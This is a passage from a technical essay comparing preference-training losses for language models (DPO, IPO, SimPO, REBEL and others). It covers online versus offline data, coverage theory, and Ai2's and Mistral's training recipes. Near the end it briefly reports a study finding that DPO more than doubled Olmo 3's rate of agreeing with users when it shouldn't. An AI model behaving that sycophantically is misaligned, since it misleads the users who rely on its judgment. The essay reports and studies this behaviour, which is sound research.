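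SimPO tries to raise that difference above its target, $\gamma/\beta$, which lay between 0.17 and 0.5 in their search. On borrowed pairs the average difference is above the target before training begins, so the model has little left to learn from many of them. On the model's own pairs the average starts near zero. DPO begins at $\rho=0$ on both kinds of data. Changing who writes the responses therefore changes how strongly SimPO updates the model, an effect DPO doesn't have, and SimPO's settings may need retuning when the data change.

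Pairs of similar responses are also harder to label. If the true rewards differ by 0.2, people prefer the better response only 55% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, and a reward model with small errors will often pick the wrong one. More pairs don't necessarily help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on between 5,000 and 40,000 self-generated pairs. Accuracy rose up to about 20,000 pairs and then levelled off, and on two tests it fell at 40,000. The paper attributes this to redundant pairs and labelling noise.

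Near-ties should hurt IPO and SLiC in particular, because both set the same target margin for every pair. DPO also has no built-in protection against near-ties if each pair has only one label.

### Does it help to know by how much a response won?

Losses that use the size of the reward gap ought to do better here, because their target margin is close to zero when two responses have nearly equal rewards. One of these is REBEL, which in every round minimises the squared difference between the scaled log-ratio margin and the reward gap. For a single pair, this is Sun and colleagues' squared-error loss with the latest policy as the reference.

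Gao and colleagues compared it with iterative DPO in a clean test on Reddit summaries. The same reward model scored the responses for both methods. REBEL used the scores themselves, while DPO learned only which response scored higher. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones:

| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL from reference, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL from reference, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
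| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 29.7 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 29.3 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 32.6 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7.9 and 7.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points across three seeds and only slightly more drift. These gaps are larger than most gaps between DPO and the methods it is usually compared with. Because the reward models were learned from data, these results show that online training against a learned reward model can work on a narrow task.

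REBEL's advantage was smaller in chat. After one round of training on the same data, generated by Llama 3 8B and labelled by ArmoRM, REBEL scored 48.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 44.9%. On Arena-Hard, they scored 34.5% and 34.0%. A second round raised REBEL's AlpacaEval score to 50.0% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.4%, and a third round improved neither. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every round used the same prompts. They didn't run a second or third round of DPO on this data, so it's unclear from this comparison whether REBEL's lead would have lasted.

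By contrast, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA found that, with two responses per prompt, offline DPO beat the squared-error loss by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval at 8B and 8.5 at 70B. One possible reason is that they paired the best response with a random one, which leaves smaller reward gaps to learn from than pairing the best with the worst, as REBEL's chat experiment did. Another is that their offline search didn't try large enough margins for the squared-error loss. For a reward gap of 0.3, the largest margin it allowed was 100, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO, which has the same quadratic shape, did best on Llama 8B chat with a target of 500.

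The KL-based loss also uses the size of the gap, but offline it only roughly matched DPO, scoring 72.8% on AlpacaEval to DPO's 71.6% at 8B and 80.9% to 82.2% at 70B. So knowing by how much a response won doesn't guarantee a better result, and the shape and scale of the loss seem to matter at least as much. With a poor reward model, the extra information could even hurt, because an inflated score produces an inflated target, whereas DPO would use only the fact that the response won. Sun and colleagues didn't include online DPO with NVIDIA's learned reward model, which would have tested this.

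## Why can sampling from the current model shrink or reverse a loss's advantage?

A loss may lead an offline comparison because it compensates for a weakness of fixed datasets. If fresh samples from the current model remove that weakness, the advantage disappears, and the loss can fall behind if its way of compensating has drawbacks. Fresh samples can also change which pairs a loss weights most heavily, and for IPO they change the policy that training converges to.

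### Responses missing from the data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The offline dataset holds a single pair, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. Here are two policies that fit that pair equally well:

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of A over B | Expected reward | $-\log\pi(\mathrm{A})$ | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
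| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Policy 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.81 | 2.41 | 1.79 |

Both policies make A nine times as likely as B, so both have a log-ratio margin of $\log 9$, or 2.20. The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses depend only on this margin, so they are the same for both policies. SimPO's loss is also the same if the responses are equally long. KTO's loss differs because its baseline rises with the policy's drift, but the difference is less than 0.003 at $\beta=0.1$ (taking the exact KL divergence as the baseline).

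Calandriello and colleagues prove more generally that if the behaviour policy never generates some possible response, offline DPO has infinitely many solutions, some of which give almost no probability to the responses in the dataset.

Equal loss doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. If the policy had a separate score for each response, training from the reference would leave C's score unchanged and end near (0.84, 0.09, 0.06). But a language model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update to A's and B's scores also changes C's, and nothing in the loss corrects the error.

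One remedy is to add a likelihood term, $-\log\pi(\mathrm{A})$, which falls as the policy makes the chosen response more probable. The term is 0.21 for policy 1 and 2.41 for policy 2, so a loss that includes it strongly favours policy 1. Such a loss could beat plain DPO by a wide margin in an offline comparison.

If policy 2 now generates the next batch of pairs, it produces C 90% of the time, and 18% of the pairs contain C alongside A or B. A judge with access to the true rewards will usually reject C in those pairs, so plain DPO will push C down without the extra term. That leaves less for the term to correct, and its advantage shrinks.

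The advantage can also reverse. If the pairs cover every response and Bradley-Terry holds, the RLHF solution $\pi^*$ already minimizes the DPO loss, so adding a likelihood term pulls the policy away from it. The term can also lower reward before the pairs cover every response, if the missing response is a good one. For example, if C had a reward of 2, policy 2 would earn 1.89 and policy 1 only 1.01.

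Fresh samples can help even if nobody labels them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, tested a method called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It runs DPO on a fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty, which it estimates on responses from the current policy. In the example, that penalty would also favour policy 1. On Reddit summaries, averaged over three seeds, HyPO won more often and drifted less:

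| Pythia model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO drift (KL) | HyPO drift (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

With Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, HyPO scored 30.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. So part of the benefit of sampling from the current model comes from controlling drift, which requires no judge. Drift control doesn't explain the whole benefit, since HyPO still scored below PPO on summaries.

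### Why chosen responses lose probability

Policy 2 gives A a lower probability than the reference does, even though A is the chosen response. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and it is common in practice. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter T5 models with IPO and tracked the log-probability of the chosen responses in the original dataset. It fell in every kind of run, and most in offline training.

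A first-order calculation explains how this happens. Write $a$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $b$ for the gradient of the rejected one's. A small step of plain gradient descent on DPO, IPO or SLiC moves the parameters along $a-b$ while the pair is still below its target margin. The two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: }\; \|a\|^2-a\cdot b,\qquad \text{rejected: }\; a\cdot b-\|b\|^2$$

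Suppose $a$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2 and $a\cdot b=1.6$. The chosen response changes by −0.6 units and the rejected one by −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8, as the loss requires, but both responses become less likely and the probability moves to other responses.

Displacement can occur even when a model trains on its own responses. Shen and colleagues found that self-generated pairs tend to be more alike than pairs from other sources, and similar responses probably have gradients that point in similar directions. The advantage of on-policy data is that the next batch is sampled from the updated model, so the judge can score responses that have become more likely.

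Displacement can sometimes help. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which the reward is a linear function of known features of a response. Their dataset omits the best response but covers the features well. DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data and moves some of that probability to the missing best response, because the model has learned from the features which unseen responses should be good. A likelihood term would resist that shift, so whether the term helps depends on how well the model generalises beyond its training pairs, which is hard to know before training.

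### Does the likelihood term still help on fresh data?

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) partly test this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. In each round, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 20 to 30 solutions to every training problem. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer became rejected ones. The model then trained with DPO plus a length-normalized likelihood term on the chosen solution. The latest model became the reference policy at the start of each round.

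| Test | Before training | Plain DPO, round 1 | With the term, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.8% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| MATH | 12.5% | 12.4% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

(The last three columns all include the likelihood term. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.)

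The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on MATH, although almost all the responses came from the model itself. (On GSM8K, the chosen responses also included the human-written solution.) These gains suggest that the term does more than make up for missing responses, which should matter less when the data is self-generated. On GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training with plain DPO but rose when the term was added. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO did not replace the term. It gave 60.3%, and displacement was worse.

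Training data can still become quite stale within round 1. Training lasted up to 5,000 steps with batches of 16, so it could use 80,000 pairs, more than one pass over the 55,000 to 60,000 available. By the end, the policy was learning from responses that a quite different model had written. Pang and colleagues also report only one value of $\beta$ for the experiment, 0.1, so plain DPO may not have had its best setting.

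Accuracy kept improving in later rounds, but every later round used the term, so the experiment doesn't show whether plain DPO would have caught up. It does separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%.

Other evidence suggests the term's value varies with the task. Shen and colleagues added an imitation term to ordinary DPO in several rounds of chat training, and it made little difference. A maths solution with the right answer is usually worth making more likely, while the better of two chat answers may be mediocre. In contrast to the three-response example, Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when other models write the training data.

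### DPO, IPO and SLiC coincide at a zero margin

Fresh samples can also bring losses together by making their updates more alike. For any loss that depends only on the margin $\rho$, the gradient on one pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\rho}\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket is the same for DPO, IPO and SLiC. Only the slope in front of it differs. With IPO in its original form, $(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, the slopes are:

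| Loss | Slope at margin $\rho$ | Slope at $\rho=0$ | With $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ | $-\beta/2$ | −0.05 |
| IPO | $2\rho-1/\beta$ | $-1/\beta$ | −10 |
| SLiC | $-\beta$ while $\beta\rho<1$, then 0 | $-\beta$ | −0.1 |

At a zero margin, each loss has the same slope for every pair, so all three losses give a batch the same gradient apart from a constant factor. IPO's gradient is 200 times DPO's, which in plain gradient descent would be like using a learning rate 200 times as high. But language models usually train with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a constant factor largely cancels. KTO's gradient also differs only by a constant factor if it weights good and bad examples equally, because its slopes for the chosen and rejected responses are then $-\beta/4$ and $+\beta/4$.

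When the reference policy equals the current policy, the margin is zero for every pair. This is the case at every step of the fully on-policy BPO runs by Xu and colleagues. With several updates per batch, the margins are zero for the first update and then start to differ between pairs.

A fixed reference brings the differences back even if every response is new. After some training, the policy has moved away from the reference by different amounts on different pairs. The table shows how hard each loss pushes on a pair, compared with its own push at a zero margin, for $\beta=0.1$:

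| Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.24 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.36 | −2 | 0 |

In a batch with one pair at each of these margins, IPO puts most of its weight on the pair at −5 and lowers the margin of the pair at 15, while SLiC gives the first three pairs equal weight and the last none. Adam can't cancel these differences because they vary from pair to pair. If the pair at −5 is mislabeled, IPO also amplifies that error more than the other two losses do.

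This argument doesn't apply to SimPO because it has no reference policy to reset. The slope of its loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta s)$, and the per-token difference $s$ already varies between pairs before training starts. At the settings Meng and colleagues used for their best Llama model, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, a pair with $s=0$ gets eight times the weight of a pair with $s=0.5$. SimPO also divides each response's gradient by its length, so the gradient of a 200-token rejected response gets twice the weight of the gradient of a 400-token chosen response, whereas DPO weights them equally. Sampling fresh responses is therefore no reason to expect SimPO and DPO to become more alike.

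Xu and colleagues' results allow only a rough check of this calculation. On average, the gap between losses narrowed with on-policy data and again with the reset, as predicted. The remaining gap of 0.9 points is close to the gap of about 0.6 that three identical losses would show by chance, given the spread between seeds.

But a gap of 3.8 points, several times its standard error, remained on helpfulness, and the calculation doesn't explain it. Step size may have mattered if the optimiser didn't fully cancel its effect, especially as the helpfulness runs lasted only 150 steps. Merging LoRA weights in these runs may also have made the model that generated the responses different from every model being trained.

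Resetting the reference has a price as well. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that it compounds the effect of the reward. If each round finds the exact RLHF solution relative to the last one, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, resetting the reference every round would raise A's probability to 72% after one round, 95% after three and over 99% after five. With a fixed reference it would stay at 72%. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the original reference for this reason. Xu and colleagues got much better scores by resetting it, but they measured win rates, which don't fall when a policy gives the same good answer every time.

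### Online IPO settles at a different policy

When a judge supplies the probability $p$ that response $y$ beats response $y'$, the combined push on $y$ relative to $y'$ from both orders of the pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{DPO: }\; p-\sigma(\beta\rho),\qquad\qquad \text{IPO: }\; p-\tfrac12-\beta\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$. At a zero margin, both reduce to $p-\tfrac12$, so each update makes responses more likely if they beat the current policy more than half the time. Away from zero, the two losses balance the judge's preference against the margin in different ways.

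IPO's version is a straight line in $\rho$, and this makes self-play possible. If the policy writes both responses, averaging the push over all opponents $y'$ gives the response's win rate against the current policy, minus a KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected update of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself. They then compare the conditions for offline and online training to settle:

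$$\text{offline: }\;\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\mu)/\beta},\qquad \text{online: }\;\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\pi)/\beta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. In the online condition, $\pi$ appears on both sides.

Offline and online IPO can learn very different policies from the same preferences. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and B beats A 60% of the time. The dataset is mostly C, the weakest response, with $\mu=(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$ over A, B and C. A then wins 81% of its comparisons against the data, and B wins 59%. With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.05$, offline IPO puts 99% of its probability on A, while online IPO settles with about 82% on B, which beats both A and C.

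Which of these policies ranks higher depends on the test. Against a fixed opponent that always writes C, A wins 90% of the time and B only 60%, but B beats A in a direct comparison. Online IPO came first in Calandriello and colleagues' head-to-head contests, which test what self-play optimises for, but did poorly against the fixed reference model in He and colleagues' experiment. The choice of opponent could have contributed to this difference, though the two studies also used different models, judges and settings.

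These preferences have no cycle, but they still don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, under which A's large advantage over C would require A to beat B. When Bradley-Terry does hold, online sampling doesn't change DPO's target. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that with only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have different solutions unless the preference is exactly 50–50.

The changed target probably doesn't explain IPO's strong online results in Xu and colleagues' experiment. A reward model gave each response a single score and the higher score won, so if response A beat B and B beat C, A would also beat C.

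### What coverage theory predicts

The three-response example is an extreme case of poor coverage. Song and colleagues measure coverage by how much a policy can exceed the reference on any response:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\; C$$

Global coverage requires one constant, $C_{\text{global}}$, to work for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a constant, $C_{\text{local}}$, to work only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, so $C_{\text{local}}$ is at most $C_{\text{global}}$.

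Their analysis assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry with bounded true rewards, that the reference policy generated the offline data, and that the learned reward has a small average squared error, $\varepsilon$, on those responses. (In DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's probabilities.) Offline DPO's gap to the best policy is then at most on the order of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while online RLHF's is at most on the order of $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided that its reward model's scores are also bounded. Without global coverage, DPO and IPO have no guarantee, because both can move probability onto responses that the reference policy never generates, which makes the KL penalty in the RLHF objective infinite.

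Online RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Song and colleagues assume that scores are bounded, and defend this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio of probabilities, which has no natural bound.

Global coverage is also impossible in practice for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the reference model must give at least one of them a probability below $10^{-450}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even the local constant can be enormous. The theorems compare worst cases, so we can't use them to predict how many points online training will gain.

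They suggest that a loss designed to cope with poor coverage should lose some of its advantage when the current policy supplies the data, but they don't rank DPO against IPO, since both have the same weakness offline. POWER-DL's lead over DPO shrank as expected on HelpSteer2 but not on UltraFeedback.

Coverage can also improve during training. Kim and colleagues study DPO in which each round's policy generates the next batch of responses. A better policy generates responses closer to the target policy's, so its batch gives more information about the target, and the next policy is better again. Their proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, labels drawn from the true preference probabilities, and large enough batches. It also assumes that all the policies, including the target, have log-probabilities that are linear in fixed features.

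Let $C$ be their measure of how poorly the starting policy may cover the target, $R$ a bound on how far the target lies from it, and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed in the learned parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, and assuming that rewards are bounded, the number of pairs needed is:

| Training | Pairs needed | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | $C/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million | 10 billion |
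| On-policy | the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

The figures use invented values of $C=1{,}000{,}000$ and $R=10$. Poor coverage makes every gain in precision harder in offline training, but it affects on-policy training mostly at the start.

Each batch must still contain roughly $C$ pairs before the guarantee applies, because if the policy almost never writes a good response, the judge has nothing useful to choose. This fits the earlier finding that weak models such as Phi-2 learned more from responses from other sources than from their own. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that draws half of each batch from a carefully chosen fixed distribution and half from the current policy. In theory, this sampler removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

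### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the gap in practice. They ran IPO online and offline on four public datasets, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. At the same KL drift, the online policies generally won more often. They also reached higher peaks, even though the researchers tuned the offline runs and left the online ones at a single setting. Tang and colleagues then examined five possible explanations:

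| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Offline training on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The offline responses are too poor | Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Accuracy on the original pairs | Offline policies ranked 60–70% correctly and online policies about half or fewer |
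| The loss compares two responses | Imitation of the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The models are too small | Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffled data are the most revealing test because they contain the same pairs as the online run, so their coverage is identical. Most of the gap still remained on three of the four datasets. Only heavy shuffling did harm.

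Neither Song and colleagues' theory nor Kim and colleagues' can explain this, because both assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on its data, and that minimum doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. The effect must come from the path that training takes. In shuffled data, many early pairs come from late policies, and the starting model assigns low probability to those responses. Tang and colleagues' last experiment is consistent with this, since offline training worked better when the starting model had generated at least one response in each pair, even though other pairs offered better responses or a sharper contrast.

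IPO did much worse when the pairs were shuffled, but imitation of the better response closely matched its online result. If two methods depend this differently on the order of the same pairs, an offline comparison can misjudge the difference between them. However, imitation isn't a preference loss in the usual sense, and Tang and colleagues didn't run the test with DPO or SLiC.

### When judging is easier than generating

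If the reward model learns from the same pairs as the offline policy, it is also unclear why sampling new responses should help. Sampling adds no information about human preferences, and compressing the pairs into a reward model can only lose some. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online RLHF and offline DPO have the same best policies under idealised conditions, where the reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds exact solutions. This holds regardless of the number of pairs or their coverage.

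The apparent conflict with Song and colleagues' result comes from the two theorems' different assumptions. When the reward model's scores are bounded but DPO's implied reward has no matching bound, the two methods no longer search the same set of rewards.

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports an experiment built to match the idealised conditions as closely as possible. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss, the same starting model, the same human preference data, the same hyperparameters and the same number of updates. For the online version, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the human pairs picked the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared the results with human-written summaries:

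| Pythia model | Before training | Offline DPO | DPO on the reward model's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 26.2% | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| 2.8B | 30.5% | 54.9% | 60.8% |

This is a single pass over self-generated data, so refreshing the samples during training can't explain its gain of about six points. Extra training doesn't explain the gain either, since a second pass over the human pairs raised the 1.4B model only to 52.2%.

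Swamy and colleagues attribute the gain to a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one. For example, a modest number of pairs may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging summaries, even if the policy that writes good summaries is complicated. Two-stage training learns this rule first, then searches only the policies that do well under it, a much smaller set than all possible policies. They also tested other explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit from on-policy sampling, and found evidence that none fully explains the gain.

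Tang and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their preference models ranked 70–90% of training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. If this account is right, online training should gain little where judging responses is as hard as generating them.

Offline training has to work out from the preference pairs which responses are better and also move the policy towards them. When a reward model labels the responses, it takes over the first task. A loss may do well offline because it learns well from scarce or noisy human labels, as KTO does by tolerating mislabelled examples. That advantage should matter less once every loss gets its labels from the same reward model, though it could matter again if the reward model makes many mistakes.

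## What do large labs run, and what does it say about offline rankings?

If offline rankings held at scale, we would expect developers to use the winning losses in their training recipes. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the French company Mistral, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published their recipes in some detail. None of the recipes discussed here includes SimPO, which led most of the single-pass comparisons, or IPO, which gained the most from online training in two of the 2024 experiments. Ai2 runs DPO on a fixed dataset before reinforcement learning, and Mistral finishes with online DPO. NVIDIA and DeepSeek list no preference-loss stage in their newest pipelines. How much these choices tell us about the losses depends on why each developer made them.

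### Ai2 tried SimPO and chose a close relative

*Tulu 3* (2024) documents how Ai2 built a family of open chat models with up to 405 billion parameters. It includes a comparison of losses by a team that needed one for a finished model and had none of its own to promote. Each run trained an early version of the model on UltraFeedback, and PPO used a reward model trained on the same data. These are the average scores over the team's benchmarks:

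| Loss | Settings tried | Average score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

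It was the only method that beat the starting model, and Ai2 adopted it. SimPO's best score was the lowest of the four.

SimPO still influenced the choice. Length-normalised DPO divides by length, as SimPO does, but keeps DPO's reference policy. According to *Tulu 3*, the original DPO paper proposed this version, but Meng and colleagues were the first to find settings that worked well, in their SimPO paper.

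The comparison is also uneven because length-normalised DPO got six attempts and ordinary DPO got one. The six scores average 54.1, below ordinary DPO's 55.2. Cutting the training from three passes over the data to one, with every other setting unchanged, raised length-normalised DPO's score from 53.4 to 57.3, but ordinary DPO was run only with three passes.

The strength of regularisation differed too. If both responses have $n$ tokens, length-normalised DPO at $\beta$ has the same loss as ordinary DPO at $\beta/n$. The best run used length-normalised DPO at $\beta=5$, which for 500-token responses is equivalent to ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.01$. Ordinary DPO ran at $\beta=0.1$, although Gorbatovski and colleagues found 0.003 and 0.005 best for chat. With a smaller $\beta$ and a single pass over the data, ordinary DPO might have matched the best run.

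Ai2's better SimPO run used the same $\beta$ and the same ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ as Meng and colleagues' best Llama model, but half the learning rate. Meng and colleagues lost nine AlpacaEval points when they halved the learning rate. Raising it might not have helped Ai2, because the two groups measured different things. Where *Tulu 3* lists the tests behind such an average, there are 12, and AlpacaEval is only one. SimPO's 5.5-point AlpacaEval lead over DPO in Meng and colleagues' run would add less than half a point to a 12-test average, while the 21 points that the SimPO model lost on GSM8K would subtract 1.75. Two teams could therefore rank the loss functions differently while agreeing on every individual test.

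In a later comparison of DPO and PPO, Ai2 trained a reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and ran PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Ai2 thought more tuning might well have improved PPO, but chose DPO because it was more economical.

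Ai2 trained the final 8B model on 271,409 pairs, most of them written by other models and labelled by GPT-4o. In 19,444 of them (about 7%), one of the two responses came from the model about to be trained. Ai2 had found that including such pairs improved the average score, much as Pan and colleagues later found with 10% on-policy data.

### Offline DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

After DPO, Ai2 added a stage that *Tulu 3* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one. PPO then trains the model with a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. At first, this stage raised the overall average only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8B model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70B model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of stages for another Ai2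 model family, with RLVR starting from the best DPO models.

By the time of *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of the recipe. Ai2 ran a modified GRPO on about 100,000 prompts for its reasoning models. Programs checked answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction following, while a language model scored chat responses.

DPO still comes first, with one pass over responses written by other models. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Ai2 assumed the larger model's answer was better, so no judge compared them. Ai2's own 7B model started with an average score of 70.3. Fine-tuning it on the chosen responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

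Academic papers usually rank losses in this regime, so an offline ranking should be directly useful to a developer like Ai2. But Ai2's experiments suggest that improving the data can help at least as much as choosing a better loss. For the ordinary chat models, Ai2 kept DPO and changed how it built the pairs. Its first pipeline took responses only from strong models, which probably made the chosen and rejected responses too similar, and the model averaged 55.4 over nine tests. Adding weaker models and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

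Ai2 also tested whether DPO's gain lasts through later training. It ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B reasoning model, with and without a DPO stage beforehand:

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| Difference made by DPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | |

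Most of DPO's average gain remained after reinforcement learning, though these scores come from a single evaluation run. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, DPO's advantage shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8, but DPO kept its advantage on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did not improve scores. If the same is true of differences between preference losses, a better loss for mathematics would help little once reinforcement learning targets mathematics directly, while a better loss for chat might still help.

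The DPO model that scores higher doesn't always lead to the better final model. Preference data tend to favour long answers, so Ai2 removed chat pairs whose two responses differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting DPO model gave shorter answers and scored lower on benchmarks, especially in mathematics, but after reinforcement learning it overtook the model trained without the filter. Ai2 suspects that shorter answers make better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response at that stage. Ai2 compared two datasets rather than two losses, but the reversal shows the risk of choosing a loss by its score right after preference training.

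Academic rankings also rely heavily on AlpacaEval, whereas Ai2 was willing to give up points on it. These are the scores of its 32B chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, after each stage:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

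Reinforcement learning lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 9.9 points and raised its AIME score by 32.6. SimPO's leads over DPO in Meng and colleagues' main experiments were all smaller than the AlpacaEval drop, so such a lead could disappear in the next stage without changing the developer's decision.

Some side effects of preference training also last. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the Qwen pairs alone. Comparing losses only by win rate could miss such a difference.

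Ai2 has continued to reuse this preference data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture from Olmo 3. Training for its preliminary chat version ends with DPO on the same pairs used for Olmo 3's chat models. Repeating DPO takes little effort once a dataset and its settings exist, which favours keeping the established loss.

### Mistral finishes with online DPO

Mistral's recipe is much closer to the online experiments. *Ministral 3* (2026) covers models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt. A reward model estimates which one people would prefer, but a response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral then trains on the pair with a modified DPO loss.

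The loss weights both orders of the pair by the reward model's estimated probabilities instead of using a definite winner, as in Calandriello and colleagues' experiment. As long as those probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, each pair has a finite target margin, which avoids the problem that IPO was designed to solve. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the loss also matches the KL-based loss from NVIDIA's controlled study, with the log-odds of the estimated probability in place of the scaled reward gap.

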